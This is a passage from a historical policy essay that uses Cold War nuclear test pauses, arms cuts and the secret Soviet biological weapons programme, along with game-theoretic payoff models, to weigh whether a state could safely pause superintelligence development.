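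Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. Bundy notes that neither government ever asked the other whether it would stop if both did. He thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that they left out the most promising one, a mutual ban on large thermonuclear tests. Such a ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue and would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil. Each side could have watched for violations with the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test, much as governments did during the test pauses that began in 1958. Bundy thought the Fermi–Rabi annex could have become such a proposal with a little more analysis and drafting, but no one developed the idea for Truman.

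### The tests that followed

The table combines York's account with a timeline by the historian Alex Wellerstein on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb, weighing over 50 tons |
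| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 400 kilotons | Partly fusion, with a design that could not reach the megaton range |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb suitable for delivery by aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | A few megatons | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

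The Mike test came three years after the advisory committee's meeting. The Soviets were about nine months behind if Joe 4 counts as a hydrogen bomb, and three years behind if only devices comparable in design to Mike count. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) supports the three-year figure. Either way, Strauss's fear that a Soviet bomb might be nearly finished in 1949 proved wrong.

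Strauss nevertheless believed that Truman had acted just in time. He later argued that if the United States had waited for a successful Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up.

### York's two alternative worlds

York tested this claim by working out what might have happened if Truman had refused. He published the analysis in 1975 and developed it in *The Advisors* (1976). He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have followed the rest of the advisory committee's advice by improving its fission bombs and continuing work on boosting. In both of his alternative worlds, the Soviets test Joe 4 in August 1953, as they did in reality. The United States detects the test at once and begins a crash programme. By then it has already tested King, a bomb as powerful as Joe 4.

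The two worlds differ in when the Soviets test a true hydrogen bomb.

| World | First true American test | First true Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York based his American dates on the pace of the real programme. If the United States had started after Joe 4 and taken as long as it did after Truman's decision, it would have tested a device like Mike in April 1956. York thought it would probably have been quicker, since theoretical work and boosting experiments would have continued in the meantime and computers had improved greatly. In his worst plausible world, the United States would therefore have finished between two months ahead of the Soviet Union and five months behind it.

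He did not think a gap of a few months would have mattered. It takes a long time to turn a successful test into a sizeable stockpile, and the United States had more production capacity.

In the scenario York considered most probable, American restraint would also have slowed the Soviets. They learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. York thought that without the test they would probably have needed some years longer to take such a large and novel step.

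York thought that even if the Soviets had somehow built a hydrogen bomb first, American fission bombs would still have kept the United States safe. Wellerstein puts the American stockpile in 1955 at 3,057 weapons and the Soviet one at 200, and the United States also had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. The commission had told Truman that hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with making more fission bombs.

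York also saw a possible benefit in a few years' delay, which might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. Both were more interested in arms limitation than their predecessors. He thought the chance of their reaching a deal on the bomb was well below 50 percent, but that the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk.

In the first trust dilemma above, pausing made sense for a state only if its rival was more likely than not to pause too. If the value of pausing alone rose from 1 to 1.9, just below the 2 for a mutual race, the chance of the rival pausing would only need to be above one in eleven. The Joint Chiefs and York in effect disagreed about the value of pausing alone.

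### Objections to the counterfactual

Wellerstein finds York's account broadly convincing, but he asks whether Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam would have found the crucial design without the crash programme. They found it in 1951, during the final calculations for a test that was a response to the Soviet atomic bomb. York assumes that a programme begun in 1953 would have produced the same idea about as quickly. If finding it had taken two years longer, the American test could have been delayed until 1958, more than two years after the Soviet test in the worst plausible world. The United States would then have relied mainly on its fission stockpile.

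It is also unclear how much the Soviets learned from American work. They reached the design so quickly that people have suspected espionage, but Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* finds only circumstantial evidence for the competing explanations. If the Soviets did not need the Mike test, York's most probable world becomes less likely, though his worst plausible world already assumes no Soviet delay.

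Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it failed politically. No president, he wrote, could have escaped severe political damage if the United States had held back alone and the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough. Even a militarily harmless gap might therefore have been politically unacceptable to Truman.

### Sakharov's testimony

Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas were the basis of both Soviet designs, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing in Moscow. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he judged that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as either "a clever feint" or a sign of stupidity. Either way, he thought, they would have avoided the trap and taken advantage of the American mistake.

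Sakharov was 28 when Truman made his decision, had no part in Stalin's decision, and wrote his memoirs in the 1980s. His judgement of what the Soviet leadership would have done is therefore an informed opinion, but it fits the other evidence. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation, and AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that Soviet leaders did not need persuading to build the bomb.

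If Sakharov was right, the Soviet leaders' preferences were those of a prisoner's dilemma, and an American pause would only have encouraged them to race. That would seriously undermine the majority's hope of leading by example. It would barely weaken York's argument, because both of his alternative worlds assume that the Soviets would have carried on regardless.

The implications of Sakharov's view are less clear for the Fermi–Rabi pledge and Bundy's test ban. If Soviet leaders could detect American tests themselves, they would not have had to believe that Truman was sincere. But they would still have had to want an agreement that preserved a large American lead in fission bombs. Stalin might have refused on grounds of relative gains even if he had been certain the United States would comply.

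### Whether York's argument carries over

York's argument depends on the abstaining state having a fallback deterrent and enough time to catch up. A democracy that abstained from superintelligence would still have its nuclear weapons, which would deter an attack if they remained usable. A Soviet hydrogen bomb could have done more damage than an atomic bomb, but it would not in itself have stopped American bombers from reaching their targets. Superintelligence might block retaliation, if it could find submarines or intercept missiles. The fission stockpile was also a good substitute for the hydrogen bomb because extra destructive power is of limited use to a state that can already destroy its enemy's cities. It isn't clear that the usefulness of extra intelligence is limited in the same way.

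The scope of a ban on superintelligence would affect which other capabilities the abstaining state could still rely on. The advisory committee wanted to forgo the hydrogen bomb while improving other weapons. A ban that still allowed advanced AI for cyber defence or missile tracking would follow the same approach. The low threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill could ban many of those systems too.

The condition about time looks harder to meet. In York's worlds, the United States has more than two years' warning of a true Soviet hydrogen bomb after Joe 4, and the Soviets then need time to build a stockpile. An AI project would be harder to spot than a nuclear test, and an intelligence explosion could leave far less time between the first warning and a decisive lead. Even if the need to build weapons slowed the rival down, the abstaining state would have to keep its researchers and computing capacity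 ready, as the United States would have done in York's worlds. How quickly it could recover would depend partly on how large its AI lead was when it paused.

York's point about Mike supports restraint. A frontrunner that does not build superintelligence avoids showing its rivals that it can be built and giving them a system to copy. This would slow a rival that relied on the frontrunner's discoveries much more than one that already knew how to proceed.

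The choice in 1950 was simpler in one respect than a government's decision about superintelligence would be, because Truman did not have to consider whether a finished bomb might escape its owner's control. Strauss wrote that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay "in human behavior", not in the weapon itself. Even the shared danger that worried the commission, radioactive pollution of the atmosphere, depended on people exploding the bombs. York's comparison leaves out the danger of losing control.

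## Nuclear test pauses and arsenal cuts offered without a treaty, 1958–1992

York had to imagine how Moscow would have responded to American restraint, but several times between 1958 and 1992 a superpower did stop testing nuclear weapons or cut its arsenal before its rival had signed anything. One case ended with a surprise series of Soviet tests, and another with both sides withdrawing thousands of warheads.

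### Two theories of reciprocity

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start disarming when neither side trusted the other enough to negotiate, which he called graduated reciprocation. One state should announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whatever its rival had promised, and invite the rival to respond in any way it chose. The next step could be larger if the rival responded, but if the rival took advantage, the state would answer in proportion and stop there. No step could weaken the state's ability to retaliate against an attack. The method starts without an agreement, but it is a form of conditional restraint because the later steps depend on what the rival does.

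The political scientist Robert Axelrod reached similar advice through two computer tournaments. For the research behind *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other over many rounds. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

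Tit-for-tat works because the game is repeated. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for a mutual pause, 2 for a mutual race and 1 for pausing alone. Let *q* be the probability that each round is followed by another. Against a tit-for-tat rival, a state that always pauses gets 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *q*). A state that races every round gets 4 once and then 2 a round, because its rival races too, for an expected total of 4 + 2*q*/(1 − *q*). Pausing is better whenever *q* is above one half. In a game with only one round, *q* is zero and racing is better, as before.

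Both methods work only if the rivals expect to deal with each other again and can see what the other is doing. A state whose rival betrays its trust must also still be able to respond. Osgood tried to ensure this by keeping the steps small and the deterrent intact. Axelrod didn't have to, because a program that cooperated with one that defected lost only a few points.

### The test pause of 1958–1961

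President Eisenhower was interested in a test pause as early as May 1954, when he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, describes Eisenhower as reluctant to overrule the commission.

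At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests. The halt was conditional on the United States and Britain stopping too, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of superpower cooperation. The pause began seven months later, after many hurried tests.

The pause rested on public statements, which grew weaker. In late 1959, as treaty talks went badly, the United States said it was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. On 3 January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western countries did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons. France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first bomb the next month.

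On 31 August 1961 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb the next day. In a televised address transcribed in Footage Farm's *President Kennedy On Disarmament and Testing* (1962), President Kennedy said that the Soviets had tested more than 40 weapons in two months, after preparing in secret for many months while their diplomats negotiated in Geneva. The largest bomb, at about 50 megatons, is still the most powerful ever exploded.

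American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets had resumed testing for both military and political reasons. In the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), dated 7 September, they judged that Soviet work on missile defences had probably created the most urgent need for tests. Western firmness over Berlin then supplied a political reason, and the Soviet leaders probably decided in late July. The intelligence official Herbert Scoville told colleagues that the Soviets had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring and had worked hard on new designs since 1958 (State Department, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*). Outsiders could detect explosions, but not the design work that had continued during the pause.

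The United States was much less ready. It resumed underground tests on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but John Foster, director of the Livermore laboratory, thought a useful series on the Soviet scale would take about a year to prepare. Within a few months the laboratories could fire some large bombs they had already designed, but they would learn little from them. Kennedy ordered preparations for atmospheric tests in November, and the American series ran from April to November 1962. The Soviet Union therefore had a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing, which mattered most for large weapons.

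At first the Soviet gains looked alarming. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that Soviet designs were highly sophisticated and that weapons of a few megatons had become lighter, according to the State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group* (1962). One Los Alamos assessment concluded that the Soviets had closed the gap in weapon design. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* was gloomier still, reporting substantial Soviet progress towards missile defence, an area in which the United States was behind.

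The alarm did not last. The intelligence agencies had already judged it very unlikely that the new designs could become usable weapons within a few months (the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961)). After more Soviet tests in 1962, a government committee reassessed the military balance and concluded in February 1963 that Soviet advances in weapons below a megaton were not of major military significance (the State Department's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee* (1963)). In August it concluded much the same about Soviet fission tests, though it noted that two years of testing had given the Soviets better tactical and defensive warheads (the State Department's *Addendum to December 20, 1962, Report of the NSAM 205 Committee* (1963)). These findings are only indirect evidence about the 1961 series. But the most serious fear had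 been a defence that could stop a large missile attack, and neither superpower ever built one.

The 1958–1961 moratorium gives realists their strongest evidence among the test pauses. The Soviet Union, an autocracy, secretly prepared to resume testing while the democracies let their readiness slip. According to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, the British government was reluctant to resume even after the Soviet tests, and its military and atomic scientists did not lobby hard for it. But the American deterrent remained intact throughout, so the United States could tolerate a delay of months.

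### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He announced new talks in Moscow on a test ban and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a treaty that left out underground tests, and on 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

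The pledge was close to what Osgood had recommended. It was small and public, and it invited a response without requiring one in advance. The United States gave up little by making it, since it had completed a long atmospheric series seven months earlier and could go on testing underground. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests without inspectors, but they could not detect small underground tests as reliably, and disagreement over inspections had held up a complete ban.

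A secret breach would also have had limited value. Kennedy (1963) announced the agreement in July in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, saying that both sides had enough nuclear power "to destroy the human race several times over", and a few illegal tests could not have changed that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless supported the treaty only with safeguards, including an active programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories and the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly. After 1961 they did not want another pause to leave the United States unprepared.

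It is hard to say how much the pledge itself achieved. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and they had discussed a test ban for years. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied these months as a trial of Osgood's approach, pointed out that both sides gave up little in their concessions. The treaty also did much less to slow the arms race than a complete ban would have, because both countries kept testing underground.

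### Gorbachev's pause, 1985–1987

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests from 6 August 1985. He said the pause would last until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States also stopped testing. He extended it several times, and it lasted 19 months. The United States conducted more than 20 tests in that time, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

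The United States refused partly because of how the 1958–1961 pause had ended. Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many officials in the Reagan administration remembered Khrushchev's return to testing and were determined "never to be taken in again". The 1961 breach had little lasting effect on the military balance, but it still made a Soviet offer harder to believe 24 years later.

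Timing mattered too, because some American officials believed the Soviets had rushed through an unusually large number of tests just before they stopped. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests, and that a mutual pause would leave the United States unable to catch up. He was objecting to a pause that both sides would have kept, which is the worry about relative gains that Grieco described. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a defence against missiles. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 summit gives that suspicion some support, because it set out how limits on testing could restrict American work on beam weapons.

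Gorbachev hurt his offer by announcing the pause publicly on 29 July 1985, a day after writing to Reagan about it. Matlock thought this was typical of Soviet offers that were not expected to lead to agreement. Just before that announcement, Washington responded with a public offer of its own, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. Each side dismissed the other's offer as publicity.

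A better announcement might not have persuaded Reagan to stop testing. In December 1985 he concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, so no Soviet restraint could have met his condition for stopping. In April 1986 Gorbachev asked visiting members of Congress, "why not test his intentions by accepting our proposal?", speaking of himself in the third person (the National Security Archive has the document). But if Reagan preferred to keep testing weapons whatever the Soviets did, their intentions did not affect his choice.

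In March 1986 Gorbachev promised to refrain from nuclear testing only until the next American test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. The United States kept testing, but he renewed the pause in May. A tit-for-tat policy would have required him to resume testing at once. Osgood had advised continuing conciliatory steps for a while without a response, since he expected a suspicious rival to doubt the first few. Some Soviet citizens wrote to say they thought the policy was risky, and Gorbachev twice used televised speeches to reassure them, according to an American analysis held by the Reagan Library. He ended the pause after an American test in February 1987.

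For 19 months, the Soviet Union held off testing while the United States continued, an outcome game theorists call the sucker's payoff. The Soviet Union could bear it, as there is little sign that the American tests weakened its deterrent. Bidgood and Revill think the pause helped to revive talks about limits on testing, which led to joint verification experiments in 1988 and to the ratification in 1990 of two treaties from the 1970s. They also cite scholars who believe that Gorbachev's persistence reduced Western distrust. The effect of the pause is hard to separate from that of his other actions, including accepting a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

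The case also goes against the realist premise that democracies comply more fully with norms of restraint, since the autocratic Soviet Union paused its tests and the democratic United States did not join it. Domestic pressure in the United States did matter eventually. After Gorbachev announced another one-year pause in October 1991, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to halt American tests, which became law in October 1992. The United States has kept to a pause ever since, according to Bidgood and Revill.

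### The cuts of September and October 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the largest of these steps. The United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield, and remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush listed matching steps for Moscow but did not wait for them. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, only his proposals for talks and a further treaty required the Soviet Union to take part.

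Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from ships. He also took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, and in some areas he went further than Bush had asked. Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992. Together the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. The NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, calls these the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date.

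Bush had avoided some of Gorbachev's mistakes of 1985. Before Bush announced his offer on television, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev and Bush telephoned him. The two leaders had also worked together on the response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Even so, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev reported that many senior Soviet officials doubted the offer was genuine. The prospect of saving money may have helped persuade them. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles when the economy was collapsing.

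Bush wanted the cuts whatever Moscow did, so their success is weaker evidence of trust than their size might suggest. A failed coup in August had made his advisers afraid that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads. He also needed to reduce spending, and the navy was already interested in giving up some of its tactical weapons. Because he preferred to hold back even if the Soviet Union did not, he faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma in game-theoretic terms.

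The promises were political and included no inspections, and NTI notes that compliance is difficult to establish. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review accused Russia of violating its 1991 commitments and estimated that it still had up to 2,000 non-strategic nuclear weapons, several times the American number. Even if the accusation is right, the United States gave up weapons it no longer much wanted and kept a strategic arsenal large enough to deter Russia. A realist could fairly reply that this is why Bush was willing to take the risk.

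Bidgood and Revill suggest that voluntary restraint may be more workable once weapons development has levelled off, though they warn against generalising from the few cases they studied. In 1985 the United States was in the middle of a build-up, but by 1991 both countries had largely finished modernising their forces. AI capabilities, by contrast, are still growing quickly, so a state that pauses gives up gains it has not yet made.

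They also recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because a rival is more likely to believe them. This conflicts with Osgood's advice to keep the ability to respond. A government could restart a suspended AI training run almost at once, so suspending it is safe but not very convincing. Dismantling the data centre would be more convincing but would leave the government more exposed if its rival carried on.

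### One decisive round or many

In each of these episodes, the side that held back kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so if it misjudged its rival, it could try again later. Realists object that there might be no second try with superintelligence. A threat to race in the next round is empty if the cheat has already won a decisive strategic advantage, so Axelrod's result would no longer apply.

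The calculation for tit-for-tat can include this danger. Suppose that when one state races while the other pauses, there is a probability *d* that it wins for good and gets 4 in every later round. Otherwise its rival retaliates and each gets 2 a round, as before. Racing is now worth 4 + *q*(2 + 2*d*)/(1 − *q*), while steady pausing is still worth 3/(1 − *q*). Pausing is at least as good only if

*q* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *d*))

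| Chance that one betrayal is decisive (*d*) | Chance of another round needed for pausing to pay (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% |

If a single betrayal has more than an even chance of being decisive, the threat of retaliation cannot deter it, however long the game might otherwise last. That chance, *d*, was close to zero for nuclear tests in 1961. Someone who expects a sudden intelligence explosion would put it much higher for superintelligence.

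One reply is that AI development happens in steps rather than in a single leap. Developers buy chips, build data centres and train a succession of models, each usually somewhat better than the last. If a rival broke a pause by training one better model, the other side could do the same before the gap became decisive. Proposals for conditional AI agreements rely on this response. Suppose development takes ten steps, and cheating on any one of them has a one in fifteen chance of being decisive. A state that cheated on all ten while its rival kept to the pause would have about an even chance of winning. But if its rival notices after the first step and retaliates, *d* is only about 7%, and pausing is the better choice as long as *q* is at least 54%.

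The reply therefore depends heavily on detecting cheating. A cheater who took five steps undetected would have a 29% chance of a decisive win, and secret AI research is more like the Soviet design work of 1958–1961, which continued throughout the pause, than like the explosions that ended it. The steps may also not stay small, and in an intelligence explosion several could pass before a government could confirm a breach and decide what to do.

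Cooperation is also harder to sustain if both sides know which step will be decisive. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither would expect the other to hold back at that step, because there would be no later round in which to retaliate. Each then has less reason to hold back at the step before, and the same reasoning can undermine cooperation at every earlier step. Uncertainty about which step is decisive would weaken this logic, as would a shared fear of losing control, if it was strong enough to turn the last step into a trust dilemma.

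## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Biological weapons give realists a stronger precedent than the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in 1961, which it announced and other countries could detect. The United States gave up biological weapons openly, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them but enlarged its own programme and hid it for almost two decades.

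### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The National Security Council had reviewed the subject for six months with every relevant agency and found that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage.

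*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how the administration reached this decision and its unintended consequences. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, another likely motive was American planners' fear that hostile poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to counter the American nuclear arsenal. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, so Nixon was trying to mislead other governments into believing the weapons were not worth having. Heavy criticism of the United States for using toxic herbicides in the Vietnam War probably influenced the decision too.

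These reasons applied whatever the Soviet Union did. The United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and as the stronger power it stood to lose if cheap means of mass killing spread. Nixon, like Bush with tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, preferred to hold back even if the Soviet Union did not. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the US government destroyed its stocks over the next few years while American and foreign reporters watched.

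### A treaty without inspections

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed this at first because earlier negotiations had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, but it changed its position in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons.

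The convention had no inspections. Milton Leitenberg, a researcher at the University of Maryland, told Congress that the British draft had provided for on-site verification and banned research, but that Washington and Moscow dropped both provisions from the text they negotiated (Leitenberg (2014), *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The United States gave up little by signing, since it had already decided to disarm, but it could not check the Soviet promise it received in return.

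### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. The new programme would use genetic engineering, which scientists in the West were then developing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but answered to a military directorate. The country's ordinary pharmaceutical industry gave it a plausible cover.

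Estimates of the programme's size vary widely. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts 47 non-military sites. It also reports an estimate by Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, some 40,000 of them at Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 institutions. Some of the difference may come from whom each source counted, because many sites also did civilian work. Even by the lowest estimate, the programme was the largest of its kind in the world.

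Zilinskas traces the expansion largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to revive Soviet biology, which decades of political interference had left far behind the West. He believed that the leadership would pay for new techniques only if they had a military use. He is quoted as saying "Offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the remark may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, needed to defend it against colleagues in the defence ministry who thought that it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

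Nixon's decision may have helped those colleagues, since they could point out that the Americans had found biological weapons useless. That is a small piece of evidence that American restraint could influence Moscow, a hope Acheson found hard to understand in 1949. But the doubters lost the argument. Soviet generals worried about China as well as the United States, and they valued a weapon that enemies did not know about and so could not prepare against. They also had good reason to think they could keep it secret.

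### What Moscow believed about the Americans

If Soviet leaders cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating too, they may have been in a trust dilemma, and better information might have changed their behaviour. If they knew that the Americans had stopped, their situation looks more like a prisoner's dilemma.

Many people in the Soviet programme heard that the Americans had never ended their own. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all had to attend briefings where the KGB made this claim, though some found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit had been superficial.

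American officials had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a campaign to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive programme continued. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the false messages stopped by the middle of that year.

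In *Polyakov's Run*, Raymond Garthoff (2000), a historian and former American diplomat, brought the possible consequences to wider attention by asking whether American intelligence had been too clever. On his account, the false story reached Moscow partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, and the Soviet leadership stepped up its biological programme at about the same time, in January 1973.

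The deception is well established, but its effect is uncertain. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also wrote that the deception "may have led to" the great expansion of work on anthrax, a passage quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

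Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former Soviet officials and senior scientists. He also noted that the Central Committee documents available to him never mention the deception, but these date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The chronology is also inconclusive. The false messages began before the expansion that Leitenberg dates to 1971, but by his dating they had stopped about 18 months before the increase that Garthoff describes.

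Even if the deception influenced the original decision, it does little to explain why the programme continued for the next 20 years. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme, because none existed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped, though they may not have told the planners and scientists below them. Those at the top may therefore have acted cynically, while those lower down sincerely feared an American programme. Moscow's archives on the decision remain closed, so historians cannot say how much the Politburo knew.

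### Exposure and denial

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The accident did not stop the programme, and it took a defector to expose it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet research institute, fled to Britain in 1989. (Zilinskas dates this to March and Leitenberg to late October.)

Britain and the United States asked Moscow in March 1990 to end the programme. Their leaders and senior officials pressed Moscow on it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that an offensive programme existed, although Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew about it. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that his foreign minister and defence minister also knew of the concealment and took part in discussing it.

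Gorbachev showed more restraint with nuclear weapons: he had paused testing and would soon match Bush's cuts. One difference is that other countries could detect a nuclear test, while a laboratory could work in secret. Another is that he did not fully control the biological programme. Soviet military officials habitually lied to him and the rest of the Politburo, and by 1990 he was politically weak and relied on hardliners for support.

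His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. He promised to close it and dismiss those responsible, but he did not dismiss them. That September Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

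A rival's leader may want to keep a promise on superintelligence and still be unable to make the army or the research institutes comply. For a government deciding whether to trust that promise, this worry is less familiar than deceit by the leader.

### What the cheating cost the United States

Moscow clearly exploited American restraint, but how much security the United States lost is disputed. In a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, Carus (2014) suggested that the Soviet violation may have been the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. He was also struck that the only usable weapons the book identified were a small bomb, apparently copied from an American design, and an aircraft sprayer. He found it hard to believe that such a vast programme had produced so little, and warned that almost nothing is known about how Soviet commanders meant to use the weapons.

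Leitenberg judged that neither system could have reached the United States, apart from Alaska. He found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for its intercontinental missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, by contrast, describes the programme as having "sophisticated delivery systems". If Leitenberg is right, the danger was mainly to America's allies in Europe and to China. That danger could have been severe in a long war, because the Soviet Union kept standby factories that could have begun mass production within a year of an order, and NATO countries were poorly prepared to defend themselves.

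No such war came, so the United States suffered no known harm. But it had unknowingly run a risk, and the good outcome does not show that the risk was small.

It is less obvious that keeping biological weapons would have reduced that risk for the United States. They would have let it retaliate in kind, but it could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its main weakness was that it did not know about the Soviet programme. Had it known, it could have worked harder on vaccines and other defences, which the convention allowed. A realist might answer that American scientists working on offensive weapons would have had a better idea of what the Soviets could achieve. That seems fair, but it must be weighed against how much Moscow learned from American work. Leitenberg found that almost every line of research in the expanded Soviet programme had a precedent in the American one, and that careless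 publication in the United States had given away technical details.

Secrecy also limited what Moscow could gain, because a government cannot deter or threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. Superintelligence might be different, since a state could use a secret system to plan a campaign or design better weapons without revealing that the system exists.

### Testing the premise of unequal compliance

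The third step of the realist argument holds that democracies would comply with a ban more fully than autocracies. The evidence here largely supports that claim, and the difference in openness between the two countries helps explain why. Reporters watched the United States disarm, and two retired Soviet generals could cite the Pentagon's published budget documents in a 1977 article accusing the Americans of research on "genetic weapons". The Soviet biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear one. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, and about 18 years passed before a defector exposed it.

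But the American case is an easy test of whether a democracy will comply with a ban. Nixon gave up weapons he did not value, and did so before any treaty required it. A democracy that complies when it gives up little might not comply if it thought a ban was denying it the most powerful technology in the world. The deception campaign also shows that agencies in a democracy can work against announced policy for more than a year without the president's own security staff knowing, although a few false messages are far easier to hide than dozens of laboratories.

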